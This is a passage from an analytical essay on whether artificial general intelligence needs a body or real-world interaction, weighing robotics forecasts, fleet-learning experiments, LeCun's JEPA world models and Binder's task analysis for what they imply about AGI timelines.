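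Without the premise, we can infer little about AGI from Brooks's dates for hands. Tan and Jaiswal, Paolo and colleagues, and *NeuroAI and Beyond* all allow virtual or simulated bodies, which can exist long before good robot hands do. Even a physical body need not have hands. Since 1991 Brooks has called a robot embodied if it experiences the world directly through its body, and he counts his company's warehouse carts, which steer around people and move at a light push from anyone who takes the handle. If general intelligence needs only that much of a body, suitable bodies are already in use.

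Brooks comes closest to holding both halves of the view. He has spent much of his career promoting embodied intelligence, as Wladawsky-Berger (2026) notes. In *The Myth Buster*, an interview in Marcus Weldon's series for Newsweek, Brooks said language models don't know what is true and need grounding in reality. He also predicts that before 2050 no robot will understand people the way a six-year-old does, which is close to a forecast about general intelligence. But he doesn't base that date on robots' lack of good hands, and in the dexterity essay he admits that language models became fluent without the grounding in the world that everyone expected them to need.

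A reader of the essay responded to this admission by arguing that robots might become dexterous from video alone, since language models succeeded even though sceptics had said they lacked the right kind of data. The reader acknowledged that the comparison is weakened because nobody has an internet's worth of data on dexterity.

Some arguments for the premise are better than the ones its likely supporters usually give. Brooks complains that current training tries to remove forces and inertia from the problem and treats robots like characters in a video game. If he is right, and if general intelligence depends on experience of those forces, even a large stock of today's robot recordings could leave out what matters most. Children also do their first experiments with their hands. Bakshi cites research by Alison Gopnik and colleagues in which children as young as two worked out what causes what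 by handling things. A machine that could only watch would find it harder to tell a cause from a coincidence. But Bakshi thinks a system could reason perfectly about causes without a history of bodily experience, and a program that changes a line of code and reruns it is also doing an experiment.

In the comments on Brooks's essay, a reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Brooks answered that she works as a law clerk, and that videos show her dexterity is very different from other people's and well below what factory work or nursing requires. That supports his claim about robots. But her case raises doubts about the joining premise, because she does skilled mental work despite her limited dexterity and without the sense he considers central to it. She still has sight, muscles and a lifetime of moving about, so her case doesn't show that a mind could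 do without a body.

The definitional thesis requires only a definition of AGI that includes tasks needing dexterous hands, so it doesn't depend on this premise. A robot might pass the coffee test with a simple gripper, but if the definition includes nursing, Brooks's dates apply almost directly.

### Every known general intelligence has a body

The argument from known examples seems to need no theory of how bodies help. People are generally intelligent and have bodies, and so does every animal that comes close to them in intelligence. Paolo and colleagues use the argument alongside the kitten experiment, and *NeuroAI and Beyond* calls humans and animals existence proofs. But an existence proof of this kind shows only that a creature with a body can be intelligent, not that intelligence requires a body.

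The examples are weak evidence for necessity because we would expect to see them either way. Evolution works on organisms that survive and reproduce, and all of those have bodies. Call the observation E, and let N be the claim that a body is necessary. By Bayes' rule, the odds on N after seeing E are the odds before, multiplied by

P(E | N) / P(E | not N)

The top of this fraction is 1, and the bottom is close to 1 because evolution would have produced only intelligences with bodies even if bodies were unnecessary. Even if we set the bottom at 0.95, someone who began 50% confident that a body is required should move only to about 51%. Known intelligences also share metabolism, sleep and a childhood, and few people think AGI needs all of these. So the argument does need a theory after all, one that singles out the body by explaining what it contributes.

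Engineering could have provided better evidence, since engineers can build things that evolution can't. But so far, no AI without a body is undisputedly an AGI. No robot has become generally intelligent either, even though researchers have worked on robot arms for more than 65 years.

*NeuroAI and Beyond* defines intelligence broadly, as adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a changing environment. This adds octopuses and dolphins to the examples of intelligence, but it would also make a body a requirement, because organisms have bodies by definition. Bakshi avoids this by defining general intelligence as the capacity to gain and use skills in any domain, whatever the system is made of. He accepts that human intelligence is then the only example available, and warns against assuming that every general intelligence must share its features.

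Bakshi, a lawyer, nevertheless takes the body's influence seriously. He cites the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who argue that people build abstract ideas out of physical ones. For example, we speak of *grasping* an idea and think of more as *up*. He also cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose patients could still reason logically but made poor decisions after losing access to bodily signals that normally guide choices. Bakshi concludes that the body shapes human concepts, but that the claim that a disembodied system can't achieve general intelligence "goes beyond the available evidence". He defends a more moderate claim, that bodily experience provides mental structures that training on language alone can't.

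That conclusion seems right about the strong claim, because Damasio's patients lost something their minds had developed with, which is different from never having had it. But the conclusion is hard to reconcile with Bakshi's own method. He includes embodiment in his list of constraints, and he keeps a constraint on that list only if *any* general intelligence would need it.

Supporters of the strong thesis could reply that if a body provides structures that language can't, and AGI must match people across the whole range of tasks, then a system without those structures will fall short somewhere. They could add that language models are not a clear counterexample, because these models learned from text written by people with bodies. Today's robot models aren't a fair test of the thesis either. Bakshi points out that they first learn words such as "cup" and "gently" from web text and pictures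 and only then learn to move, the reverse of how a child learns. Supporters could say that a machine must start with its body, and that researchers have barely begun to build such machines.

The reply would be stronger if its supporters could name a task that a bodiless system keeps failing for this reason. They would also have to rule out easier remedies, since Bakshi's moderate claim compares a body only with language. He does report Harnad's argument that a model trained on images as well as text has merely exchanged a Chinese–Chinese dictionary for a Chinese–image one, because it still handles the images as statistics. That could help the supporters by ruling out video, though it might not, and it doesn't obviously rule out a simulated body that acts and sees what happens. Most writers who argue that a body is necessary would accept a simulated one.

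## The view that a body is required but the wait will be short

Few people have argued in a single work that AGI both needs a body and will come soon. Two essays from before 2025 come closest, and enough time has passed to check some of their predictions.

### Two early essays

In a 2022 essay on embodiment, Gopalakrishnan defined AGI as AI at least as good as a person in every respect. AGI therefore needs a body by definition. A purely digital system might replace software engineers, run a laboratory and write fine poetry, but people would still need food, clothes and deliveries, which it could not provide. Gopalakrishnan also made a testable prediction about learning, that a model trained only on language and images would be unable to control a body precisely because it would know too little about how that body's motors respond. The essay gave no date for AGI.

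In 2024, Eric Jang, who then led AI at 1X, a maker of humanoid robots, argued that AGI without a body and AGI in a robot should arrive at roughly the same time. He thought that the hardware was ready and that both faced the same engineering problems. Any program that acts in the outside world, he said, runs into difficulties that roboticists already know. A program can't reliably predict what will happen after it orders a taxi, just as a robot can't reliably tell whether flipping a switch turned on the light. In both cases, developers have to search enormous logs, detect when a model can't handle a situation and get it to improve from its own experience.

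In 2022, Jang described joining the company as a contrarian bet that digital data might not be enough for AGI. He wrote that humanoid companies stood to win everything if embodiment turned out to be the bottleneck, but he didn't say that AGI must have a body.

So far, robotics has not kept pace with AI software. In August 2026, The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* reported that AI-powered robots still struggled with many simple tasks, such as untangling cables and chopping vegetables. Jang (2026), in *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics*, describes a year of continuous improvement in coding models but places robotics only at the start of a similar climb. Facing the same problems did not guarantee that the two fields would solve them at the same time, because AI software had far more data and could retry a failed request without causing physical damage.

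Jang, who has since left 1X, remains optimistic. In 2024 he expected general-purpose robots to appear seemingly overnight, as ChatGPT had. He now expects steady progress, perhaps over just 12 to 24 months, with the first two or three general-purpose home robots on sale in October 2027. They would tidy objects away, fold laundry and perform a few party tricks for several thousand enthusiasts, but would not replace a human worker.

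Jang's outlook has changed less than his reasons for it. He used to believe that home robots would need millions of hours of teleoperated recordings from customers' homes. He now thinks a model can learn most of its general skills from other sources, such as video from wearable cameras, and needs only a little data from the robot it will control. He also reports that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, general models that millions of people use, have begun to do robot tasks quite competently without specialised training. That counts against Gopalakrishnan's prediction, at least for tasks that don't demand much precision.

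It also makes the two halves of the view harder to hold together. If a model needs less of a robot's own experience, the wait is shorter, but the case that it needs a robot's body at all is also weaker. This doesn't undermine the strong thesis on its lenient reading, because the people wearing the cameras have bodies.

### Robots that share what they learn

The usual argument for a short wait relies on a feedback loop that developers call a data flywheel. A company puts a useful robot to work and records what it does. The recordings improve the model that controls it, the better robot attracts more customers, and the larger fleet produces more recordings. Every robot receives the improved model, including new ones.

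A robot's skill is stored in a file of numbers, so a new robot can start at the fleet's current level of skill. Children can't copy skills this way. A girl who has learned to ride a bicycle can give her brother advice, but her sense of balance is in her nervous system, so he has to practise and fall off too. Copying also weakens the lesson of the kitten carousel. Showing a robot another robot's recordings may be like strapping it into the passive seat, but copying the trained network is more like giving the passive kitten the active kitten's brain.

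Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, tried the loop on 16 two-armed robots made by the Chinese company AgiBot. One model controlled all the robots, which had eight tasks, including restocking shelves, brewing tea and packing shoes. The model first trained on existing recordings, including failures. The robots then worked for four hours, with people stepping in when necessary, while a central computer learned from their successes and failures and kept sending them updated versions of the model. The average score reached 0.95, compared with 0.76 for a model that had only copied demonstrations. Most of that gain came before the robots started work, since training on the older recordings had already raised the score to 0.88.

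*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tested whether robots that contributed nothing also benefit. Up to 96 robots practised, and the researchers then tried the resulting model on two others of the same type. Their success rate at packing a phone and its accessories into a box rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Whenever a robot failed during practice, the system took up to three seconds of recording from just before the failure, searched the whole fleet's successes for similar moments, and trained more heavily on what those robots had done. In a smaller trial with 16 robots, the success rate fell from 86.7% to 64.2% without this search.

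The experiment shows that copying works, but the loop depended on people to reset the scene and mark each attempt as a success or a failure. When the operators went to lunch, all 96 robots stopped for an hour. The researchers also trained a separate model for each of their five tasks. Copying between different kinds of robot is harder. *Physical AI* points out that even after researchers convert commands to a common format, the same numbers can move two robots differently.

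### What robotics leaders expect

Most recent predictions of when capable robots will arrive come from people whose companies sell robots, the software that controls them or the chips that run it. These people gain when customers and investors expect success soon, but they also know more than outsiders about what their machines can do.

Sergey Levine, a professor at Berkeley and co-founder of the robot-software company Physical Intelligence, gave the most careful version of this view in Patel's 2025 interview *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. He focused on when the flywheel of deployment and improvement would start, not when robots would be finished. He hoped a robot would be doing something people really wanted done within one or two years, and thought "single-digit years" very realistic. When pressed for a median date for a robot that could run a household by itself,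 he said five years, or 2030. If that robot arrived then and had all the bodily experience AGI needs, requiring a body would delay AGI only if everything else were ready sooner.

In January 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said the "ChatGPT moment" for physical AI was nearly here. Abhinav Gupta, co-founder of Skild AI, which supplies software for other companies' robots, thinks the breakthrough is real but will come more gradually, one deployment at a time (Tutova 2026, *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here*). The chief executive of the Chinese robot maker Unitree expects it within one or two years and thinks OpenAI's GPT-7 will power it, according to TechRadar's *Robots could get a ‘ChatGPT moment’*. His forecast is optimistic about robots but fits poorly with the strong thesis, because the breakthrough would come from a company best known for chatbots.

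Gao Yang, chief scientist of the Chinese company Spirit AI, expects a "GPT-3.0 milestone by mid-2027", according to Reuters' *Chinese ‘robot brain’ startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026). Reuters takes this to mean that humanoids will complete most general-purpose tasks on spoken instructions, but Gao said only that the robot will carry out a series of reasonable actions "to attempt the task". He expects industrial uses over the next one to two years and simple commercial service work after that, and says homes are far harder than either. His company's robots succeed 90% of the time at simple tasks in living rooms arranged for the purpose.

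Comparisons with GPT models can make these dates sound closer to AGI than they are. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-6 in 2026. If robots are now in their GPT-2 era and improve at the same speed, they will reach the equivalent of today's language models in about 2033. Jang's timeline of 12 to 24 months would require them to improve several times faster. They might, since their developers can reuse methods and whole networks that language-model developers had to invent, but the analogy alone gives no reason to expect it.

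None of these forecasts gives a date for AGI itself. Bernt Børnich, the head of 1X, comes closest to linking robots to AGI. Koetsier, in *1X Launches Humanoid Robot World Model Lab*, quotes him as saying that "you can't fine-tune your way to AGI" for robots. Børnich objects to adding robot data as an afterthought to a model that has already learned everything else. His claim is about how to build a general robot. A lawyer's or a mathematician's work might not require robot data, and Børnich would need a separate argument to show that it does.

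### Whether robots can be useful before they are general

The loop is hard to start because nobody will buy large numbers of robots that do nothing well, and no robot is good at every task yet. The first customers must therefore pay for narrow work, and recordings of that work must help robots become general-purpose.

Levine accepts the first condition. He says that the more narrowly a company defines the job, the sooner the robot can begin. There is evidence that such jobs exist. Physical Intelligence describes robots from a partner company, Ultra, packing real customers' orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. When the developers added data from another partner, Weave, to the model's pretraining, missed grasps fell by 42% and human interventions by half. Spirit AI has tens of robots at the battery maker CATL and the retailer JD.com. But the work doesn't yet pay for the research. According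 to Sacra, which researches private companies, Physical Intelligence had no revenue of its own as of October 2026.

From there, Levine expects the scope to widen as it did for coding assistants, which first wrote single functions and later took on larger pieces of work. A robot that starts by making coffee might eventually run the coffee shop. He thinks this will be easier than it was for self-driving cars, because most mistakes with dishes or laundry do little harm, and the robot can correct them and learn from the correction. People working beside the robot can also help it improve. Once Physical Intelligence's model was good enough, the company's researchers found that they could improve it by telling it what to do next, without steering the robot's arms.

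He also argues that skills begin to combine once training is varied enough. One of his company's laundry robots accidentally picked up two T-shirts. When the second got in the way of folding the first, the robot threw it back into the bin, which nobody had set out to teach it. It did the same when the researchers repeated the situation. If this happens widely, robots won't need a separate set of recordings for every job. Each robot's work doesn't need to be varied either, because a shared model can learn from one robot that packs parcels and another that stocks freezers.

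But paid work tends to be repetitive, and repetition helps these models least. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), robots coped better with unfamiliar places and objects when their training included more places and objects. When both varied, using a quarter of the demonstrations gave almost the same results as using all of them. A warehouse robot that packs its millionth parcel at the same bench therefore adds very little useful data. Factory managers also try to remove surprises, which makes the data less varied. As a robot improves, it fails less often, so a growing share of its recordings shows it doing what it could already do. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) warns that common conditions can swamp the rare cases that matter most.

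Some narrow jobs still offer more variety than others. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) found that variety of tasks matters more than the number of demonstrations of each, but that variety of scenes helps a robot cope with changed conditions more than variety of skills does. A robot that only clears tables, but does so in five hundred restaurants, might teach a model more than one that does ten jobs in a single factory, though the model would still learn nothing about unrelated tasks such as changing a bandage.

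Patel raised a different objection: language models are already in use everywhere, yet no obvious flywheel has enabled them to learn every job in the economy. Levine replied that one exists but still depends on people, who study how a model behaves and then adjust it. He added that robots have an advantage because a badly folded shirt is easy to see, whereas someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out. The advantage is smaller when a mistake is hidden, such as a loose screw inside a machine. *Physical AI* finds that flywheels have worked best where a robot can easily detect success, as in grasping, where it can detect whether it is holding something. Language models are also a poor precedent because ChatGPT's developers found broad data before they found customers, so it could already discuss almost anything when it was released. Robot companies hope to find customers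 first and broad data afterward.

On present evidence, the loop can make robots reliable at tasks they can already partly do. It is still unclear whether it can take them from a few paid jobs to general ability, and *Physical AI* says that the measurements needed to show whether a flywheel is improving a system are largely missing. Jang remarked in 2024 that robotics companies that start in a narrow field never seem to break out of it. His solution is to sell to enthusiasts, who he thinks will put up with a robot that is interesting but not very useful, and whose homes will each give it a different setting to work in.

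Other companies pay people to record varied data. Reuters reports that Spirit AI employs about 1,000 contractors who wear recording equipment at home or in factories. The company can therefore collect data before its robots are useful. But it has to keep paying for every hour of recording, and people, rather than robots, perform nearly all the actions.

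## The view that interaction or a world model is required, but not a body

On the weak thesis, an agent could get all the interaction it needs inside a computer, so nobody would have to wear a camera or steer a robot to produce an AGI. Some supporters of this view think nothing more is required. Others think today's language models couldn't make proper use of that interaction, so researchers must first invent a different kind of AI. The second group has much more reason to expect a long delay.

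### Four marks of intelligence

Ma and Narayanan compared five published definitions of intelligence and concluded that anything with four properties would satisfy them all. The properties are motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. Their case against the need for a body is that none of the four requires more than grounding:

- **Motivation** requires an agent to rank some states of the world above others. A model that only predicts symbols has no such ranking, so something outside the symbols has to supply one, such as people's ratings of its answers. Some theories trace motivation to an organism's need to stay alive, which would favour a body. Ma and Narayanan treat survival as one very hard, long-lasting goal, and think an equally hard goal in a digital world would do.
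- **Prediction** doesn't even need grounding, in their view, because language models predict text well enough to pass for people in conversation.
- **Understanding causes** requires an agent to act and see what changes. The rules have to be consistent, but they needn't be physical. An agent that deletes a file and sees which programs stop working has learned something about causes.
- **Learning from experience** requires a way to tell good outcomes from bad ones and a way to find actions that lead to better ones. Programs do both in chess and Go, at a level far above any person's.

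Their imagined agent, which earns money online, would have all four. The person's target is its goal, it predicts what will sell, it sees which of its actions bring in money, and it does more of what works. The agent, not the person helping it, has to come up with all the ideas.

Ma and Narayanan don't specify how rich the agent's world must be. A chess program arguably has all four properties within chess, and nobody thinks it is generally intelligent. Their standard for intelligence is also lower than AGI, since they hold that an agent can be intelligent without knowing anything about the physical world if it has mastered its own environment. An AGI has to match people across the whole range of tasks, including answering questions about what happens to a dropped bottle. So someone could accept their argument and still think that AGI needs a body.

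### What their concession does to the date

Ma and Narayanan expect AI to arise first from embodiment, because a consistent simulated world is so hard to build. Since the weak thesis allows either source of experience, enough of it becomes available at the earlier of two dates:

T_interaction = min(T_robots, T_digital)

Suppose, using invented dates, that robots could supply the necessary experience by 2038, a digital world could supply it by 2045, and everything else AGI needs will be ready in 2032. AGI would then arrive in 2038, six years late. A supporter of the strong thesis with the same estimate for robots would give the same date. If Ma and Narayanan are right that robots will supply the experience first, AGI won't arrive any sooner even if it doesn't need a body.

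The digital route still matters if it might be quicker. If there is a 30% chance that a good enough digital world exists by 2032, and robots otherwise arrive in 2038, the average delay falls from six years to about four.

The concession is also hard to reconcile with their thought experiment. The money-earning agent works on the internet, which already exists, so nobody has to build a simulated world for it. If the internet is rich enough to produce general intelligence, developers can take the digital route now; otherwise, the example supports their conclusion less than it seems to. They also assume that the agent's computing and energy cost almost nothing. That is fair in an argument about what is possible, but those costs would affect when AGI could actually be built.

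### Predicting without the pixels

Yann LeCun holds the best-known version of the view that AI needs a new architecture. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build one. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he called the industry's reliance on language models to reach human-level intelligence "complete BS".

LeCun wants machines to have a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. A driver who slows down early because he imagines braking on ice is using something like one. In *Learning Abstractions*, an interview by LeCun and Manyika (2026), he explains why he doesn't think developers can get a good world model by training on video the way they train on text. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is limited. Nobody knows how to do that for every possible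 next frame of a video.

Most of the detail in a frame is also impossible to predict. Anyone who sees a bottle falling towards concrete knows that it will smash, but not where each splinter will land. A model that has to predict every pixel is penalized for misplacing the splinters. LeCun wants it to predict a summary of the scene that leaves the splinters out. He compares this to the gas law PV = nRT, which predicts the pressure of a gas while ignoring the movements of its individual molecules.

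He calls his design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper LeCun co-wrote, describe a small one that learns from recordings of images and actions:

1. An encoder turns the current image into a list of 192 numbers, zₜ.
2. A predictor takes that list and the action aₜ, and produces a guess at the next list, ẑₜ₊₁.
3. The encoder turns the actual next image into its own list, zₜ₊₁.
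4. Training adjusts both networks to make the following sum smaller:

‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · R(Z)

The first term measures how wrong the guess was. With that term alone, the encoder could give every image the same list, which would make prediction perfect but useless, a failure researchers call "collapse". The second term prevents this by penalising a set of lists, Z, whose numbers don't spread out in a bell curve in every direction. The constant λ sets how much that penalty counts.

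To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal as a list of numbers and tries many sequences of actions in the predictor. It picks the sequence whose final predicted list is closest to the goal's, carries out the first few actions, then looks again and makes a new plan.

Planning takes much less computing when a world model doesn't generate pixels. LeWorldModel finishes a plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than a competing model built on a large pretrained image network. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, reports that an earlier JEPA from Meta needed about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes for a method that generated pixels.

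### Results and dates so far

LeWorldModel has only 15 million parameters, and one graphics chip can train it in a few hours. It seems to have learned some physics. Its prediction error rose sharply when an object suddenly jumped to another place, but a sudden change of colour had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. Its main weakness is that it can plan only a short way ahead, because errors build up with each predicted step.

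LeCun's remedy is a hierarchy in which higher levels predict further ahead and in less detail. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun and others at his company co-wrote, tested this on a simulated four-legged robot that had to get through a maze. The model succeeded 18% of the time with one level, 39% with two, 73% with three and 63% with four. The higher levels kept track of where the robot was but lost the positions of its legs, although the researchers hadn't told the model which mattered more.

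Film of real robots was harder because the room in the background was easier to predict than the moving arm. The encoder kept information about the room and discarded information about the arm, which made the model's plans useless. The researchers fixed this by also training the model to identify which action connected two consecutive states. After that, two levels did better than one. But the researchers scored the plans only by how closely these followed a human operator's recorded movements, and they name control of a physical robot as a next step.

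Meta, LeCun's former employer, has taken that step with a related model. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of robot activity, about three-quarters of a robot-year. They gave a robot arm a photograph of the desired result, and the model planned how to achieve it. The largest model grasped objects in 67% of attempts, lifted them in 50% and moved them to a new place in 27%. A robot foundation model from Physical Intelligence moved objects to a new place in 53% of attempts but never succeeded at lifting. The comparison is rough because that model took written instructions instead of photographs and had different training.

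These results offer some evidence on whether an idea is still missing. As Zholus and colleagues used more computing power, their models' errors fell along a curve predictable from the smaller models. Abilities also appeared in a sensible order: moving the arm, then carrying an object, then reaching around an obstacle. Pushing an object to a target came last and took about a hundred times as much computing as moving the arm. This looks like steady progress on an idea researchers already have. But the curve was also flattening out, and the largest models were close to the best they could do with the existing data and training. The estimated limit improved when the researchers used sharper images and trained the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two. So at least part of the limit came from the training recipe, and raising it didn't take a conceptual breakthrough.

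LeCun gives only rough dates. His 2024 estimate was several years to a decade. In the interview with Manyika he gives no estimate, but says that the field still needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs" and that a new idea can take five to thirty years to change an industry. According to FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*, he hopes for industrial uses in 2027, but has also indicated that there may be no product for about five years. FutureSearch's median date for the company's first public release is March 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to June 2030. It gives a 21% chance that the company's world model beats leading language models on a recognised test before 2028. The forecaster admits to believing in language models. None of these dates is a forecast for AGI.

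### How long it takes to find a missing idea

LeCun argued at a conference in July 2026 that a small child learns more about how the world works by looking around than a chatbot can learn from everything written on the internet (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). If that is right, the world already has plenty of useful video, and AGI would be delayed by the lack of a good way to learn from it rather than by a shortage of robots. Building more robots wouldn't necessarily help researchers find one.

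The simplest way to turn a missing idea into a date is to assume that researchers have the same chance of finding it every year. Call this rate h. The chance that they still haven't found it after t years is e^(−ht). Setting this to one half gives the median wait:

t = ln 2 / h ≈ 0.69 / h

At 5% a year the median wait is about 14 years, and at 15% it is under 5. The average wait, 1/h, is longer (20 years at 5% and just under 7 at 15%) because some searches take very long.

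LeCun speaks of a few breakthroughs, which makes the wait longer than if only one were needed. The table shows the wait for three, each with the same rate. Researchers might look for all three at once, or they might have to find each one before starting on the next.

| | 5% a year | 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait for one idea | 14 years | 4.6 years |
| Chance of finding one idea within five years | 22% | 53% |
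| Median wait for three ideas, sought at once | 32 years | 11 years |
| Median wait for three ideas, one after another | 53 years | 18 years |

The delay to AGI is shorter than these waits if other work goes on at the same time. If everything else needs another five years anyway, a single missing idea, found at a rate of 15% a year, has a slightly better than even chance of causing no delay. But developers also need time to turn an idea into a working system, and ten years of development after a 4.6-year search would put AGI in about 2041.

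### Where the yearly rate could come from

One way to estimate h is from the record of failure. Laplace's rule of succession says that after n years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). LeCun says he had worked on predicting video for at least ten years before prediction succeeded with text, so the search goes back to about 2008. Eighteen years without success gives 1/20, or 5%. Counting instead from 2022, when he proposed JEPA, gives 1/6, or about 17%, and shortens the median wait from about 14 years to about 4. Far more people and money are devoted to the problem now than in 2008, which is a reason to give the early years less weight and lean towards 17%.

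Forecasters could also estimate h by counting past breakthroughs. If AI research produces an idea as important as the transformer (the design behind today's language models) every three years, and one in five such ideas is the missing one, h is 1/15, or about 7% a year. The three-year interval is open to argument, and the one-in-five figure is a guess.

Forecasts of nearer events can also be used to estimate a rate. FutureSearch gives LeCun's company a 21% chance of winning a test of physical reasoning within about a year and a half, which is roughly 16% a year. But the company could win the test without having found what AGI needs, and someone else could find it first.

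The yearly chance of finding the idea, h, could rise because AI can help with the search. If AI doubles h from 5% to 10%, the median wait falls from 14 years to 7. If h starts at 5% and doubles every three years, the median wait is about six years. LeCun expects that for a long time AI will work like a staff of diligent research assistants, while scientists choose what to work on. Even assistants could speed up the search considerably when experiments are as cheap as training LeWorldModel. They would help less with work like RoboJEPA, which involved more than 50,000 planning trials on real and simulated robots. If half of the time goes to waiting for training runs and robots, speeding up the other half can at most double the rate.

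LeCun's argument doesn't rule out language models helping to find the idea that replaces them, since he thinks they are useful.

### Whether today's agents already interact enough

Developers already train agents by trial and error on computers, for example by having them write programs and run them to see whether they work. This is the loop of observing, planning and acting that Ma and Narayanan ask for. If the weak thesis requires nothing more, it implies no delay.

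This kind of training also weakens part of LeCun's case. He says that a "pure" language model can't search for a solution, but he accepts that some systems produce many candidate answers and use a second network to choose the best. He calls this a very primitive form of search, and thinks a machine should search through abstract summaries of the world instead of through words. The disagreement is then about whether primitive search can never reach some solutions or is only inefficient, in which case more computing could make up for it. Jang reports that general models have begun to do robot tasks without specialised training, which suggests that they can learn useful things about the physical world without LeCun's architecture.

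Some supporters of the weak thesis would say that these agents still don't learn in the right way, because their parameters usually stop changing once training ends. But Ma and Narayanan count changes to an agent's external state as learning, so an agent that saves notes on what worked and reads them before its next job would qualify. Paolo and colleagues want machines to keep revising what they know, so they probably wouldn't consider saving notes enough.

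A more serious objection is that digital worlds leave out too much of what makes the real world difficult. Ma and Narayanan reply that a computer can reproduce a continuous signal exactly if it samples often enough, that human senses have limited resolution, and that combining text with images and sound conveys more than any of them alone. These are good answers to a worry about recording quality, but an agent that learns by acting needs a world that responds to its actions. For example, a perfect recording of a river doesn't show where the water would go if someone built a dam.

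Experiments with small world models give the objection some support. LeWorldModel did worse than two rivals in its simplest test environment, a pair of connected rooms, and Maes and colleagues suspect that the recordings were too uniform. Zhang and colleagues found that higher levels learned to drop detail only where some things changed much faster than others. For example, the position of a walking robot's legs changes faster than the robot's position in a maze. In tasks such as pushing a block, where the difference was small, the higher levels dropped very little. A model's surroundings can therefore limit which abstractions it learns. But each of these small models learned from a single simple world, and the internet is far more varied.

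For a lot of desk work, thinness may not matter. An agent that practises bookkeeping in accounting software uses the same program as a human bookkeeper, so it faces no gap between simulation and reality. The objection is stronger when the screen leaves out something important. An engineer who reads that a beam has a "minor crack" may need to look at it, or at least to have seen enough cracked beams to know what to ask.

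## The view that general intelligence comes first and robots follow

An AI that has never had a body might still be good at controlling robots. If so, robotics would not delay AGI. AGI would arrive first, as software, and then help solve the remaining problems in robotics.

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that an AI able to do essentially all the work people can do remotely could also run machines. He makes the argument briefly in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) and at greater length in his series on the AI industrial explosion, where he counts a system with that ability as AGI. Remote work includes mechanical engineering and animation, and doing all of it well would require real-time control, spatial reasoning, a sense of how objects move and the ability to keep learning. People have used remote manipulators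 to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, which shows that a skilled operator doesn't have to be in the room. Binder doesn't think today's models are close to AGI, and his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

Part of this view is true by definition, because steering a crane from a distant office is already a remote job, so an AI that can do *all* remote work can steer cranes. The claim is more interesting if it excludes such jobs. The question is then whether an AI that had mastered only programming, design and paperwork could quickly learn to steer the crane. Binder accepts that an AI could be good at office work and useless with machines, but he thinks progress is unlikely to produce such an AI.

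### Tasks in an economy that builds robots

In his series, Binder works out which physical jobs would need doing in an economy that existed mainly to build more robots, chips and factories. He first identifies the industries it would need, using the US government's input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. He then uses O*NET, a database of what American jobs involve, to break those industries' occupations into tasks, and weights each task by the number of people who do it.

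| What the task requires | Share of tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No body, or the economy doesn't need the task | More than half | Paperwork, routine data collection, coordinating a plant |
| Operating a machine | 6% | Driving, working a crane |
| Perception | 8% | Reading an instrument, measuring a part |
| Moving about and using hands | 33% | Assembly, installation, repairs |

Binder thinks an AI with human-level intelligence could handle machine operation and most perception if it had the right sensors. About half of the hands-on work is in factories, where engineers can redesign the process to suit a robot. Another 32% is outdoor work such as construction, and the remaining 18% is maintenance and repair. He considers repair especially hard to automate because each breakdown is different and the broken part may be in a cramped space. He guesses that if we had to automate everything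 today, we would fail at a few percent of the tasks, such as plugging in a connector that nobody can see or threading floppy cables through a machine.

Binder asks how fast production could grow, and his figures suit that question better than a general one about human work. He leaves out nurses, waiters and babysitters because an economy devoted to building robots doesn't need them. Someone whose definition of AGI includes nursing therefore can't use the 33% as an estimate of how much work requires hands. Binder also admits that he hasn't graded construction tasks one by one, but judges from their general character that machines could do them.

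### Split hooks and numb fingers

Binder agrees with Brooks that no robot hand comes close to a human one, but he doesn't think most tasks need a hand that good. Some people who have lost an arm farm, weld and work in construction using a split hook, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable and essentially no sense of touch. People with anaesthetised fingertips grip too hard and fumble quick movements, but they can still pick up a glass filled to the brim without spilling it. Some people with permanent numbness learn to guide their hands by eye.

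The woman with numb fingertips in Brooks's essay took four times as long as usual to light a match. Whether that matters depends on the job. A robot that works day and night has 168 hours a week to a person's 40, so it could take four times as long to pack each box and still pack as many in a week. But a nurse who took four times as long to find a vein would be much less useful.

A test of household skills gives Binder some support. Benjie Holson, who worked on robots at Google for eight years, set a series of tasks that he thought were beyond current machines, and Physical Intelligence's robots did most of them within months. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson said he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. The company's robots rely entirely on cameras, and he concluded that he had "wildly underestimated"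 what simple grippers could do. He has since set harder tasks, which robots had not completed when Binder wrote.

The examples of hooks and numb fingers show that an intelligent controller can make up for a poor hand. But a welder with a hook has always had a body, so these examples can't tell us whether intelligence needs a body to develop.

### Bad brains or bad bodies

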